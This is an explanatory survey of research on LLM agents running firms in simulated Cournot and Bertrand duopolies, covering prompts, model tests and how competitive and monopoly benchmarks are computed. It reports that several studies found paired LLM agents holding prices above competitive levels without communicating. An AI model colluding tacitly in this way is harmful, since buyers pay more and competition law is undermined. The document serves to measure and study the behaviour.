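# Measuring collusion between LLM agents in simulated duopolies: Cournot–Nash and monopoly benchmarks, scores and tests

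## Duopoly, best response and collusion: the background

A duopoly is a market with two sellers, the smallest in which a firm's profit depends on what a rival does. Economists since Antoine Augustin Cournot in 1838 have used it to study how far competition between a few firms lowers prices. The two sellers may compete until little profit remains, or they may hold back output and share what a monopolist would earn. Since 2024, researchers have studied which of these happens when a large language model (LLM) runs each firm. They let two LLM agents choose quantities or prices over many periods in a simulated market, then compare the result with the outcomes that economists calculate for competition and for monopoly.

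### The market

Demand is the relation between the price of a good and the amount that buyers take. In a simple linear market it might be

price = 100 − Q/2,

where Q is the total output of both firms. If the firms together bring 60 units to market, the price is 70; if they bring 80, it falls to 60. Marginal cost is what it costs a firm to make one more unit. Let it be 40 for both firms, however much they make. A firm's profit is then the price minus 40, times the number of units it sells.

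Buyers gain from the market too. Someone who would have paid 90 for a unit and gets it for 70 is better off by 20. Consumer surplus is the sum of these gains over all units sold. When firms cut their total output, the price rises and consumer surplus shrinks, which is why competition authorities care about collusion.

In Cournot competition, each firm chooses a quantity, and total output determines the market price. Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, mention crude oil, coal and wholesale electricity as markets where economists have found something like Cournot competition. In Bertrand competition, the firms choose prices, and buyers decide how much each firm sells. Buyers go to the cheaper seller if the two products are identical, but a price cut wins over only some of the rival's customers if the products differ somewhat. In both kinds of market, the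 firms choose at the same time, so neither sees the other's current choice before making its own.

### Why each firm leaves the monopoly outcome

A firm's best response is the choice that maximises its current profit given its rival's choice. When each firm's choice is a best response to the other's, neither can increase its profit by changing only its own choice, and the pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium. This is called a Cournot–Nash equilibrium if the firms choose quantities and a Bertrand–Nash equilibrium if they choose prices. The monopoly outcome is the pair of choices that maximises the firms' joint profit, as if one owner ran both.

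The Cournot–Nash and monopoly benchmarks differ because an extra unit of output lowers the price of every unit on the market, including the rival's, but a firm working out its best response counts only the loss on its own units. It therefore produces more than a joint owner of both firms would want.

Suppose each firm in the linear market can make either 30 or 40 units. If both make 30, the result is the monopoly outcome, and if both make 40, it is the Cournot–Nash equilibrium. The profits are as follows.

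| | Firm B makes 30 | Firm B makes 40 |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A makes 30** | A 900, B 900 | A 750, B 1,000 |
| **Firm A makes 40** | A 1,000, B 750 | A 800, B 800 |

If B makes 30 units, A earns 900 by making 30 and 1,000 by making 40. If B makes 40, A earns 750 by making 30 and 800 by making 40. A therefore does better with 40 whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both make 40 and earn 800 each, although they would earn 900 each if both made 30. Buyers benefit, because they get 80 units at a price of 60 instead of 60 units at 70. The firms are in a prisoner's dilemma, the standard example in game theory of two parties whose individual interests lead them away from the result both prefer. The dilemma is not specific to these numbers. Waltman's 2011 doctoral thesis, *Computational and Game-Theoretic Approaches for Modeling Bounded Rationality*, shows that a linear Cournot duopoly becomes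 a prisoner's dilemma when firms can choose only between the Nash quantity and a lower one that is above the monopoly level.

### What repetition changes

Most firms compete repeatedly, so each can threaten to retaliate if the other produces more. Suppose each firm makes 30 units as long as the other does, but switches to 40 in every later period if the other ever makes more. A firm that deviates gains 100 in profit once (1,000 instead of 900), then loses 100 in every later period (800 instead of 900).

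Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the firm values later profits. Economists express this with a discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 by which a firm multiplies next period's profit to compare it with this period's. With δ = 0.9, a loss of 100 counts as 90 if it comes next period and 81 if it comes the period after. The losses add up to 100 × δ/(1 − δ), which exceeds the single gain of 100 when δ is above one half. (A firm free to choose any quantity would gain slightly more by jumping to 45 units, which raises the threshold to about 0.53.) A moderately patient firm therefore has good reason to stay at 30. Economists call this restraint tacit collusion because it needs no agreement or communication between the firms.

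The general result is the folk theorem, so called because it circulated among game theorists before anyone published it. Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, gave the version closest to the example. As Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) restate it in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, sufficiently patient players in a game with no end can sustain any outcome that is better for all of them than a Nash equilibrium of the one-period game. They use the strategy above, in which everyone returns permanently to the one-period equilibrium after any deviation. Fudenberg and Maskin also proved a broader result for two players, who can sustain any pair of average payoffs that gives each player more than the worst the other could force on it. In this version, the punishment need last only a set number of periods.

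The folk theorem shows that collusion is possible among patient firms, not that it is likely. Making 40 units in every period, regardless of past play, is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, as are many outcomes between that and collusion. Lin and colleagues add that the existence of a cooperative equilibrium does not guarantee that a particular agent can reason its way to it. Finding out what a given kind of agent does therefore requires running the market and observing its choices.

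Cooperation also depends on the game having no end. Suppose both firms know that period 50 is the last. No firm can be punished after period 50, so both make 40 in that period. Nothing a firm does in period 49 can then affect period 50, so both make 40 in period 49 too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier period, so the firms never start to cooperate. Economists call this backward induction, and it applies whenever the one-period game has a single Nash equilibrium, as the linear Cournot market does.

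However, Fudenberg and Maskin note that both anecdotes and experiments point to cooperation among people when the number of repetitions is finite but large. One explanation they discuss is that keeping a reputation for cooperating becomes worthwhile if each player thinks there is a small chance that the other is not strictly rational. Still, announcing the last period gives agents a standard theoretical reason to compete. Lin and colleagues ran their markets for 50 periods but hid that number from the agents, whom they told to maximise long-run profit. They also used backward induction to justify their benchmark. If nothing links the periods, profit-maximising firms should play the one-period Cournot–Nash equilibrium in every period, so that equilibrium is the benchmark for a market without collusion.

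### Firms that learn by trial and error

The first agents that researchers tested in this way were much simpler than LLMs. Waltman and Kaymak (2008), in *Q-learning agents in a Cournot oligopoly model*, put Q-learning algorithms in charge of the firms. A Q-learning algorithm starts with no knowledge of the market. It keeps a score for each action it can take, and after each period it updates the score of the action it has just used:

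new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × profit just earned.

The learning rate α sets how much weight recent experience gets. The algorithm usually picks the action with the highest score but sometimes tries another, and it experiments less over time. A version with memory keeps separate scores for each situation (for example, each combination of last period's quantities) and can add the discounted value of the next situation.

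Waltman's thesis reprints the study in full. The price was 40 minus total output, and marginal cost was 4. Between two and six firms chose whole-number quantities from 0 to 40 for a million periods, with 100 runs for each setting. For two firms, total output is 24 in the Cournot–Nash equilibrium and 18 under monopoly. The total output of two firms without memory ended up between 20.8 and 22.8 on average, depending on the learning rate. With memory, the average was 20.8 when firms ignored the future and 19.6 when they had a discount factor of 0.9. All of these averages are below the Cournot–Nash level but above the monopoly level.

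The result for firms without memory is odd because they cannot remember a deviation and so cannot punish one. The reasoning behind the folk theorem therefore gives them no grounds for restraint. Waltman attributes the result to how the algorithms experiment. In the version he analyses, a firm experiments less when the gap between its best score and the next best is wide. The gap is wide when both firms produce little and earn high profits, so they rarely change their quantities. At the Nash quantities the gap is narrow, so both firms are more likely to try a lower quantity in the same period and find that it is more profitable. When the rate of experimentation is fixed, the effect typically disappears and the firms spend most of their time at the Nash quantities.

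Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, suspected that the earlier firms had failed to learn an optimal strategy, and said that output fell even further among firms that were short-sighted and had no memory. That second claim fits Waltman's figures for memoryless firms in markets of four or five, but not for two firms, where the far-sighted firms with memory cut output the most. The main worry still stands, because firms that could not punish anybody also produced well below 24.

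Their own experiment used price competition instead. Two Q-learning firms sold somewhat different products and chose among 15 prices, from just below the Bertrand–Nash price to just above the monopoly price. Each firm remembered both prices from the period before. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 markets for each setting of the algorithm, and ran each one until neither firm's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods. They scored average profit on a scale from 0 at the Nash equilibrium to 1 at the monopoly outcome. Across all the settings they tried, the score was between 0.7 and 0.9.

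They also tested what kept prices high. In markets that had settled down, they forced one firm to cut its price for a single period. The other firm responded by cutting its own price, and the two then raised their prices back together, in most cases within five to seven periods. The cut left the firm that made it worse off in more than 95% of cases. High prices also largely disappeared when punishment could not work. With a discount factor of 0.35, the score fell to 0.16, not much more than the coarse list of prices could produce by itself, and firms without memory also had only modest scores. These results are much better evidence of collusion than high prices alone, because they are what one would expect if the threat of retaliation were keeping prices high.

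The algorithms learned slowly. With the learning settings at the middle of the range that Calvano and colleagues explored, a market needed 850,000 periods on average to settle, or about eight years at five minutes a period. Each algorithm has 3,375 scores to fill in (15 prices for each of 225 possible pairs of past prices) and updates only one per period, while its rival is also changing. A firm could train its algorithm in a simulation beforehand, but the algorithm would still have to adapt to a new rival. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained algorithms with new partners, the collusion score dropped from about 0.85 to about 0.2. It recovered in less than a tenth of the original time, which is still tens of thousands of periods.

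### Why LLMs reopened the question

It was therefore fair to doubt whether any of this could happen outside a simulation. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) give two main reasons for this doubt: the older algorithms need a long and costly training period, and competitors can easily exploit a firm that adopts one. They argue that LLMs avoid both problems. An LLM has already been trained on large amounts of text before it sets its first price, and it can perform well in many environments. A firm can start using one by giving it a goal in ordinary language. Some companies seem to be doing something like this, since Fish and colleagues cite reports that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have adopted generative AI pricing tools.

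Fish and colleagues used the price-setting market of Calvano and colleagues but replaced the Q-learning firms with LLM agents. These agents reached supracompetitive prices (prices above the one-period Nash level) within runs of 300 periods. Lin and colleagues studied LLM agents in Cournot competition.

Replacing Q-learning firms with LLM agents creates two difficulties. First, the repeated Cournot duopoly is a textbook example, so an LLM's training data may well include it. Lin and colleagues chose a less familiar version with two products partly for that reason. Second, an LLM agent has no explicit discount factor. In a Q-learning firm the programmer sets this number, and Calvano and colleagues found that collusion faded when they lowered it. As Lin and colleagues acknowledge, nobody clearly understands how LLMs weigh future profit against present profit, and this may depend as much on the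 wording of the prompt as on the model.

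## How an LLM agent is put in charge of a firm

An LLM takes in text and returns text. It cannot observe a market by itself and keeps no information between requests, so researchers write a program that runs the market and sends the LLM one request per firm in each period. They use "agent" to mean the LLM together with the text that the program supplies.

### One period, step by step

If the program runs the linear market, with price = 100 − Q/2 and a marginal cost of 40, a period goes as follows.

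1. The program assembles a prompt for each firm. The prompt contains the firm's goal, some facts about the market, the results of earlier periods and the notes that this agent wrote last time.
2. The program sends the two prompts separately, so neither agent sees the other's prompt or reply.
3. Each agent replies with some reasoning, new notes and a number. Say that A chooses 35 units and B chooses 30.
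4. The program extracts the two numbers and computes the outcome. Total output is 65, the price is 67.50, and the firms earn 962.50 and 825.
5. The program adds these results to the history, replaces the old notes with the new ones and assembles the next pair of prompts.

In a price-setting market, the agents choose prices in step 3 and the program computes each firm's sales from them in step 4. If a reply does not follow the required format, Fish and colleagues' program repeats the request up to ten times and then stops the run.

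The agents cannot send each other messages, so one can influence the other only through its choices in the market. Fish and colleagues also ensured that the providers did not train their models on the agents' requests, so nothing an agent wrote could reach its rival through training.

Fish and colleagues build each prompt from five components. The first states the LLM's goal, which is to help a user set a price, with the user's long-run profit as the top priority. The sentences that follow this goal vary between experiments, and they affected prices considerably. The second component gives basic market information, namely the cost of making one unit and a price above which no customer would buy. The third is the market history, with both firms' prices and the agent's own sales and profit for each of the last 100 periods. The fourth is the agent's notes from the previous period, in one file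 for plans and another for insights. The last component is a set of instructions to write down observations and thoughts, then new content for both files, and finally a price.

An LLM writes its reply from beginning to end, so reasoning can affect the price only if it comes first. Asking for the reasoning first, known as chain-of-thought prompting, improves LLMs' performance on complex problems. It also gives researchers a text to study, although an agent's stated reasons may not be its real ones.

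Fish and colleagues deliberately do not give the agent the demand equation, mention that its competitor is a computer program, or suggest that it should punish price cuts or avoid price wars.

An agent therefore has very little information at first. In one example for period 2, the unit cost was $1 and the price ceiling was $4.51. The agent had charged $1.50 in period 1 while its rival charged $2.76, and had sold 87.58 units for a profit of $43.79. In its notes, the agent explained the low price as a way to attract customers and collect data before raising the price step by step. In another run, the rival's price had fallen from $3.75 to $1.80 by the end of period 9. The agent recommended in its notes staying 25 to 50 cents below the rival, but both firms had just cut their prices from $1.85 to $1.80 in the same period, so neither had undercut the other.

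### Three set-ups compared

Lin and colleagues kept this loop, including the two files of notes, but had the agents choose quantities of two products. *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (Deshpande and Jacobson, 2026) also adapts the loop to Cournot competition. Its firms make one product, and each firm also decides how much of a fixed surplus, up to 20%, to invest in lowering its production cost.

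| | Fish and colleagues | Lin and colleagues | Deshpande and Jacobson |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Choice in each period** | Price | Quantities of two products | Quantity and investment |
| **Periods in a run** | 300 | 50 | 300 |
| **History shown** | Last 100 periods | Last 15 periods | All past periods |
| **What the agent sees of its rival** | Its price | Nothing directly; the agent's own market shares imply the rival's quantities | Nothing directly; total output implies the rival's quantity |
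| **What the agent knows of demand** | No equation; a price that no customer would exceed | No equation; a warning that more than 100 units bring losses | No equation; one past quantity and the price that went with it |
| **Horizon stated** | No | No | No |

An agent cannot punish a deviation that it does not notice, so it matters what the agent can see of its rival. In the market of Fish and colleagues, an agent can see a rival's price cut directly. In the quantity markets, it has to calculate its rival's output from its own output and market share. For example, if it made 40 units and had half the market, its rival also made 40. At least some agents did this. One that ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet recorded in its notes that the rival had abandoned product A and was making 85 units of product B. The calculation doesn't work for an agent that makes none of a product, because its market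 share is then zero whatever the rival does. That agent can infer the rival's output only from the price.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested how much this information matters in a price-setting market. Prices ended up 22% above the competitive level when both agents were well informed, and 7% above it when one agent had less access to its competitor's past prices.

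If the demand equation is hidden, the agents must first find out how price and sales are related, so high or low prices early in a run may only be experiments. This is why Fish and colleagues and Deshpande and Jacobson base their main figures on the last 50 of 300 periods. A market that lasts only 50 periods gives the agents much less time to finish experimenting.

### Testing whether the model can price at all

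A high price in a duopoly is poor evidence of collusion if the LLM cannot work out which price is profitable. Fish and colleagues therefore first tested each candidate model as a monopolist. They gave it the goal and the usual information, but no rival, and ran the market three times, for 300 periods each. A model passed if its prices settled, with the 10th and 90th percentiles over the last 100 periods both within 5% of the monopoly price.

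Of the five models tested in the winter of 2023–24, only OpenAI's GPT-4 passed, in all three runs. It came close to the best price within 100 periods and then earned 99% of the maximum profit in 96% of the remaining periods. Claude Instant settled on the wrong price in every run. GPT-3.5 settled in only one run out of three, also on the wrong price. Claude 2.1 refused to continue in two of its runs, in one case because its advice might "manipulate prices or take advantage of consumers". Meta's Llama 2 did not produce valid replies.

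The test rules out gross incompetence, but a monopolist's problem is easier than a duopolist's. A monopolist's best price stays fixed, whereas a duopolist's best price changes whenever its rival changes price. A model could do well as a monopolist and still be slow to discover, in a duopoly, that a price cut would raise its profit.

Deshpande and Jacobson tested models against a rival that always produced the Cournot–Nash quantity. GPT-4 reached the equilibrium in all three runs, after 30 periods on average, while GPT-4o did so in two runs and GPT-4 Turbo in one. They then used a rival that played its best response to the previous period's output. In the three runs with GPT-4, the average price was within 1% of the equilibrium price.

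This is closer to what a duopoly demands, but the prompt makes the test easier than it looks. It gives the firm's last output as 150 units, its investment as 20% and its price as 1, which are exactly the equilibrium values, so an agent could pass by repeating them. The other two models failed, so passing was not automatic, but this does not show that GPT-4 worked out the answer from market data. The same feature strengthens the later experiments, in which two GPT-4 agents were given the competitive quantity of 150 units and each moved to making much less.

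Before their main experiments, Keppo and colleagues tested whether their agents, which ran on the open-source reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, could find the monopoly price and the Bertrand–Nash price of a one-period market. The agents found both to within 5%. Lin and colleagues describe no such test for the six models they used, so it is harder to tell whether their agents showed restraint or played poorly. Poor play is still an unlikely explanation for supracompetitive prices in general, since Fish and colleagues found them again when they repeated their experiment with the far more capable GPT-5.2 in February 2026.

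### Memory, units, randomness and hints

Because the LLM keeps nothing between requests, an agent can keep a plan only by writing it down. Fish and colleagues measured how much this helps by giving a GPT-4 monopolist two files of notes, one for plans and one for insights, and erasing one, both or neither after each period. They ran the market 12 times in each condition. The agent reached the monopoly price in all 12 runs with both files, in all 12 without the insights, in 11 without the plans, but in only 6 without either. Agents in every condition still wrote notes before choosing a price, so they all had the same room to think and differed only in which notes they could read later.

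Notes also affect how long a firm can punish its rival. Suppose a firm plans to make 40 units forever once its rival stops limiting its own output to 30. It can do this only while it has a record of the deviation. In the markets of Lin and colleagues, a deviation drops out of the history after 15 periods, and after that the agent can act on it only if its notes mention it.

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), a position paper with experiments on DeepSeek-R1 agents, argues that models trained to reason at length need no separate notes because their reasoning serves the same purpose. It also claims that GPT-4 could collude only with the help of notes. The evidence does not establish this second claim, because Fish and colleagues ran whole markets without notes only for a monopolist. Their result shows that notes help GPT-4 find a profitable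 price, but not whether two GPT-4 agents could collude without them.

The choice of currency unit may also affect the agents' prices, though it should not. Multiplying every price and cost by ten leaves the economics of the market unchanged, but an LLM may tend to choose certain numbers. Fish and colleagues therefore set the unit cost at 1, 3.2 or 10 in equal numbers of runs, scaled all prices to match, and divided by the same factor before comparing results. If the agents tended to choose a price of 2 regardless of the unit, this would look like collusion at a unit cost of 1, where the monopoly price is 1.92. At a unit cost of 3.2 or 10, the same price would lose money, so the tendency could be detected.

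The temperature setting controls how random an LLM's choice of words is. Fish and colleagues set it to 1, which gives moderate randomness, as did Deshpande and Jacobson. Lin and colleagues tried 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and found that the agents divided the market at all three settings. Because of the randomness, two runs with identical settings can end differently, so a single run is weak evidence. Fish and colleagues ran 21 markets for each of the two main versions of their prompt, and Deshpande and Jacobson ran nine with two LLM agents.

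Some randomness is useful, though, when both firms use the same model. In a symmetric market, the two agents start with the same prompt, so without randomness they would give much the same answer, and a researcher could easily mistake their matching choices for coordination.

All three studies used the same model for both firms in their main experiments. Lin and colleagues did so to attribute the outcome to the model itself rather than to a mismatch between two models. Real competitors may well use different systems, though Fish and colleagues argue that identical agents are plausible, since OpenAI's GPT Store already offers ready-made pricing assistants that several sellers could adopt. When Keppo and colleagues tried mixed pairs, a larger and a smaller LLM raised prices by 21%, almost as much as two identical ones, but an LLM paired with a Q-learning firm raised them by only 2% to 8%. Results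 from identical pairs therefore seem to hold in some mixed markets but not in others.

Finally, researchers often give the agents hints that keep them from wasting periods on absurd choices. In the demand model of Fish and colleagues, sales never fall quite to zero, however high the price. Their prompt includes a price ceiling to discourage agents from trying extreme prices. They set it at 2.34 times the price that a monopolist owning both firms would charge, a factor they picked at random between 1.5 and 2.5. The ceiling is well above both benchmarks, and an agent can't work back from it to the monopoly price by a simple rule.

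Lin and colleagues warn agents in the prompt that producing more than 100 units of "aggregate product" will cause losses. Each product has the demand curve of the linear market, and the marginal cost is 40 or 50. If the firms together make 100 units of one product, its price falls to 50, so the warning is accurate for a product that costs 50 to make, but losses on one that costs 40 start only at a higher output. An agent could also read the warning as a limit on its own output of both products together. One GPT-4.1 agent apparently did, as it wrote that an output of "up to 100 units, ideally 75" limited how aggressive it could be.

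Even on that reading, the hint does not force the agents to collude, since a firm in these markets makes between 67 and 73 units in total at the Cournot–Nash equilibrium, depending on the costs. But the hint does discourage a firm from flooding the market, either to experiment or to punish its rival.

### Why the agents' patience is undefined

None of the three prompts includes the number of periods, so an agent has no known last period from which to start backward induction. Lin and colleagues argue that this, together with the instruction to maximise long-run profit, in effect simulates an infinitely repeated game.

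Besides a hidden end, the theory of repeated games requires a discount factor δ. Two firms can sustain 30 units each in the linear market only if δ is above about one half. The agents are given no value for δ, and outside observers cannot determine one directly.

A discount factor can reflect both how much a firm prefers early profit to late profit and how likely it thinks the market is to continue. A firm that values all profit equally but sees a 10% chance that each period is the last will behave as if δ were 0.9. If it sees a 60% chance, it will behave as if δ were 0.4 and should not cooperate. An agent with no information about the horizon has to guess this chance, and its guess may change during the run. Lin and colleagues number the rounds in the history, so an agent that has reached round 49 might suspect that round 50 is the last. Another agent might assume that the firm will be in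 business for years.

The wording of the goal also leaves the time horizon unclear. "The long run" could mean twenty periods or a thousand. Lin and colleagues also tell the agent that it can achieve long-run profit by maximising profit per round, which, taken literally, could be read as advice to ignore the future. Deshpande and Jacobson ask for maximum profit without mentioning the long run.

This limits what one can conclude from a run. If two agents compete, they may have been too impatient to collude, or patient enough but failed to coordinate. If they hold back output, nobody can check whether the theory would have predicted it, because the prediction depends on a value for the agents' patience, which is missing.

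Fish and colleagues tried to make their agents less patient by adding to the prompt that profit received sooner is always preferable to profit received later. The average price hardly changed, from 1.689 under the original wording to 1.685. However, the instruction doesn't say how strongly to prefer early profit. A firm with a δ of 0.99 prefers it, and so does one with a δ of 0.1, but only the first has reason to collude. The agents could therefore follow the instruction and still be patient enough to keep prices high.

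Keppo and colleagues wrote a time horizon into each agent's goal. Prices were 22% above the competitive level when both agents had a long horizon, 10% above it when one had a long horizon and the other a short one, and about equal to it when both had short horizons. This matches the theory, so LLM agents can respond to patience when the prompt specifies it. The result does not show how patient they are when the prompt doesn't specify it, as in the three set-ups above.

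## Computing the Cournot–Nash and monopoly outcomes by best response

To judge whether two agents held back output, a researcher needs the Cournot–Nash and monopoly outcomes for comparison. Both follow from the demand equation and the firms' costs, so the researcher can compute them without running any agents. A few lines of algebra are enough in the linear market. Richer markets need a numerical method, which the linear market helps illustrate because the correct answer is already known.

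### Best responses in the linear market

Lin and colleagues use price = 100 − Q/2 for each of their two products. Take one product. A firm has a marginal cost of c and makes q units, while its rival makes r. If the firm makes slightly more, it receives the price for the extra output and pays c for it. The extra output also lowers the price of the q units that the firm already sells, by one half per unit added. The firm should therefore expand as long as the price minus q/2 is above c, and stop when the two are equal:

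100 − (q + r)/2 − q/2 = c.

Solving for q gives the best response:

q = (100 − c) − r/2.

If the result is negative, the firm produces nothing. Each extra unit from the rival reduces the firm's best response by half a unit. As a check, the margin (price minus c) should equal q/2 at the best response, so the firm's profit should be q²/2.

Suppose both firms have a marginal cost of 50. In equilibrium, each firm produces q = 50 − q/2, so q is 33.3. Total output is 66.7, the price also happens to be 66.7, and each firm earns 555.6.

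A single owner of both firms would count the fall in price on all Q units, not just one firm's share. The condition becomes 100 − Q/2 − Q/2 = c, so Q = 100 − c. With c = 50, the monopoly output is 50 units, the price is 75 and the joint profit is 1,250.

If one firm has a cost of 40 and the other a cost of 50, the low-cost firm's best response is 60 − r/2 and the high-cost firm's is 50 − r/2. Substituting the second into the first gives q = 35 + q/4 for the low-cost firm, so it makes 46.7 units and its rival makes 26.7. The price is 63.3. A joint owner would have the low-cost firm make everything, producing 60 units at a price of 70.

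| Marginal costs | Nash quantities | Nash price | Nash profits | Monopoly output | Monopoly price | Joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 and 40 | 40 and 40 | 60 | 800 and 800 | 60 | 70 | 1,800 |
| 50 and 50 | 33.3 and 33.3 | 66.7 | 555.6 and 555.6 | 50 | 75 | 1,250 |
| 40 and 50 | 46.7 and 26.7 | 63.3 | 1,088.9 and 355.6 | 60, all from the low-cost firm | 70 | 1,800 |

How collusive a price is depends on the firms' costs. If either firm has a cost of 40, a price of 70 is the monopoly price. If both have a cost of 50, the same price is two fifths of the way from the Nash price to the monopoly price.

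### The iterative algorithm

Lin and colleagues compute the Cournot–Nash equilibrium by letting two simulated firms take turns to play their best response until nothing changes. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, used the same method with the same settings when they repeated the experiment with newer models. It works like this:

1. Set every starting quantity to 100.
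2. Hold firm 2's quantities fixed and find the quantities that maximise firm 1's profit.
3. Hold firm 1 at its new quantities and do the same for firm 2.
4. Compare the results with those of the previous round. If no quantity has changed by as much as 10⁻⁸, stop. Otherwise go back to step 2.
5. If the quantities are still changing after 100 rounds, report a failure.

In steps 2 and 3, the program searches for the most profitable quantities within the firm's capacity of 100 units. It uses SLSQP, a general-purpose optimisation routine from the Python library SciPy, instead of the best-response formula. The linear market does not need such a general routine, but with it a researcher can change the demand equation or the costs without redoing the algebra.

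The first rounds for one product are easy to compute by hand when both firms have a cost of 50. Firm 1 faces a rival making 100 units, so its best response is 50 − 50 = 0. Firm 2 then faces a rival making nothing and chooses 50. Firm 1 responds with 25, firm 2 with 37.5, firm 1 with 31.25, and so on.

| Round | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Firm 1's distance from 33.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50 | 33.33 |
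| 2 | 25 | 37.5 | 8.33 |
| 3 | 31.25 | 34.38 | 2.08 |
| 4 | 32.81 | 33.59 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 33.20 | 33.40 | 0.13 |

The error shrinks by a factor of four each round because a firm's best response moves half a unit for each unit its rival moves. If firm 2 is 4 units above its equilibrium quantity, firm 1 responds by going 2 units below its own, and firm 2 then moves to 1 unit above. In exact arithmetic, the changes fall below 10⁻⁸ in round 18, well within the limit of 100 rounds.

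The stopping rule measures how far the quantities moved in the last round, not their distance from the equilibrium. A method that converges slowly can take tiny steps while still far from the equilibrium. Here, however, the error falls fourfold each round, so the remaining error is only a third of the last change.

A numerical optimiser also makes a small error in each best response, say at most δ. Each update halves the existing error and adds at most δ, so errors do not build up over the rounds and the quantities end up within 2δ of the equilibrium. *Robustness of Dynamics in Games* (2023) derives a bound of this form for a linear Cournot duopoly, from any starting point, and extends it to firms that move in turn.

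With linear demand and constant marginal costs, a duopolist's best response falls by half a unit for each unit the rival produces, whatever the particular numbers. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, study a Cournot game that amounts to a market with price = 15 − Q and no costs. The best response to a rival output of r is 7.5 − r/2, which gives 5 units each at the Nash equilibrium and 3.75 each if the two split the monopoly output equally. Yao and colleagues report that LLM agents told to think only about the current round gave their best response, and that repeated play then led to the Nash equilibrium. The prompt they print for this instruction comes from their other game, in which agents bid for shares of a resource, and it includes the profit formula. An LLM agent that has to infer the demand equation from past results has a harder task.

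### One equilibrium or several

The algorithm returns one pair of quantities. If a market has several equilibria, the algorithm finds at most one of them, and its output does not show whether others exist. The linear market with one product has only one equilibrium, because the two best-response lines cross only once.

Lin and colleagues say that their setting meets the conditions for a unique equilibrium and refer to Gaudet and Salant (1991), in *Uniqueness of Cournot Equilibrium*, for these conditions. A well-known pair of sufficient conditions for markets with one identical product carries the names of Fisher and Hahn. They are easiest to state with p for the price as a function of total output, and primes for rates of change:

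- p′ + q × p″ < 0: extra output from a rival reduces what a firm gains in revenue from one more unit of its own.
- p′ < c′, where c′ is the rate at which marginal cost changes with the firm's output: marginal cost may fall as a firm grows, but not as fast as the price does.

In the linear market, p′ = −1/2 and p″ = c′ = 0, so both conditions hold. Von Mouche and Quartieri compare several such results in *Equilibrium Uniqueness Results for Cournot Oligopolies Revisited*.

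Gaudet and Salant proved uniqueness without assuming "non-degeneracy". An equilibrium is degenerate if a firm makes nothing but would neither gain nor lose by making a first tiny amount. Suppose the low-cost firm in the linear market has a cost of 40 and its rival a cost of 70. The low-cost firm makes 60 units and the price is 70, which exactly equals the rival's cost, so the rival makes nothing. Earlier uniqueness results did not cover such cases. Gaudet and Salant point out that they often arise in multistage games, where firms make some other decision before competing in quantities.

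The market of Lin and colleagues has two products, and each firm has one capacity limit for both. A result about a single product doesn't directly cover this, but there is another way to show that the equilibrium is unique. For one product, consider the function

F = (100 − c₁)q₁ + (100 − c₂)q₂ − (q₁² + q₂² + q₁q₂)/2.

If firm 1 changes its quantity while firm 2's stays fixed, F changes by exactly as much as firm 1's profit, and the same is true for firm 2. Economists call F a potential, and a game that has one is a potential game. Plotted over all pairs of quantities, F is a dome with a single peak. At the peak, neither firm can raise its profit alone, so the peak is a Nash equilibrium. Anywhere else, at least one firm can raise its profit by changing its own quantity. With two products, the potential is the sum of the potentials for each product, which is also a dome. Each firm's capacity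 limit rules out some quantities, but the sum still has only one highest point among the rest. Lin and colleagues are therefore right that their equilibrium is unique, even with the shared capacity.

Taking turns works because each best response increases the potential, moving the pair of quantities higher up the dome. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Oscillations in Cournot Games with Best Response Strategies*, give the same reason that firms updating at different times eventually reach the equilibrium.

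A small change to the costs can create more than one equilibrium. Suppose both firms again have a marginal cost of 50, but each also pays a fixed cost of 400 in any period in which it produces. The market then has three equilibria. In one, both firms make 33.3 units and each earns 555.6 before the fixed cost, so neither gains by shutting down. In the other two, one firm makes 50 units and the other makes nothing, because the second firm's best positive output, 25 units, would earn only 312.5 before the fixed cost of 400.

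Starting from 100, the algorithm would set firm 1's output to 0 and firm 2's to 50, then stop. It would report the monopoly output as the competitive benchmark, so two agents that shared the market at monopoly prices would look fully competitive. Starting from 35, it would find the symmetric equilibrium. When the conditions for uniqueness fail, a researcher should at least run the algorithm from several starting points.

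### When capacity matters

The algorithm still works with a capacity limit, because the optimiser applies the limit at each step, but the simple formula is wrong whenever the limit binds.

In the market of Lin and colleagues, the capacity limit of 100 units per firm does not bind at the equilibrium. In their main setting with unequal costs, firm 1 makes product A for 40 per unit and product B for 50, and firm 2 has the opposite costs. At the equilibrium, each firm makes 46.7 units of its cheaper product and 26.7 of the other, or 73.3 in total. The limit binds only in round 1 of the algorithm, when firm 1 chooses 10 units of A and none of B. Firm 2 would then like to make 45 units of A and 60 of B, which is 5 over the limit. It cuts each by 2.5 so that the last unit of either product is worth the same to it.

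A tighter production limit would change the Cournot–Nash benchmark. Suppose each firm can make only 60 units in total. Each firm's equilibrium quantities fall to 40 units of its cheaper product and 20 of the other. Total output of each product is then 60 and the price is 70, the same as under monopoly. The firms are still competing, but they can't make enough to lower the price. A researcher who ignored the limit would take 63.3 as the competitive price and mistake a price of 70 for full collusion. Only the division of production would differ from the monopoly outcome, in which each firm makes 60 units of its cheaper product and none of the other.

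### Moving at the same time

The algorithm updates the firms in turn, whereas LLM agents in these experiments choose at the same time. If two firms each respond to the other's quantity from the previous period, the error halves each period, which is slower than in the algorithm. Starting from the monopoly quantities of 25 each (with a cost of 50), they would move to 37.5, 31.25, 34.4, 32.8 and 33.6, coming within 1% of the equilibrium after five periods. A run of 50 periods is therefore long enough for firms that know the demand equation and play best responses to get close to the equilibrium.

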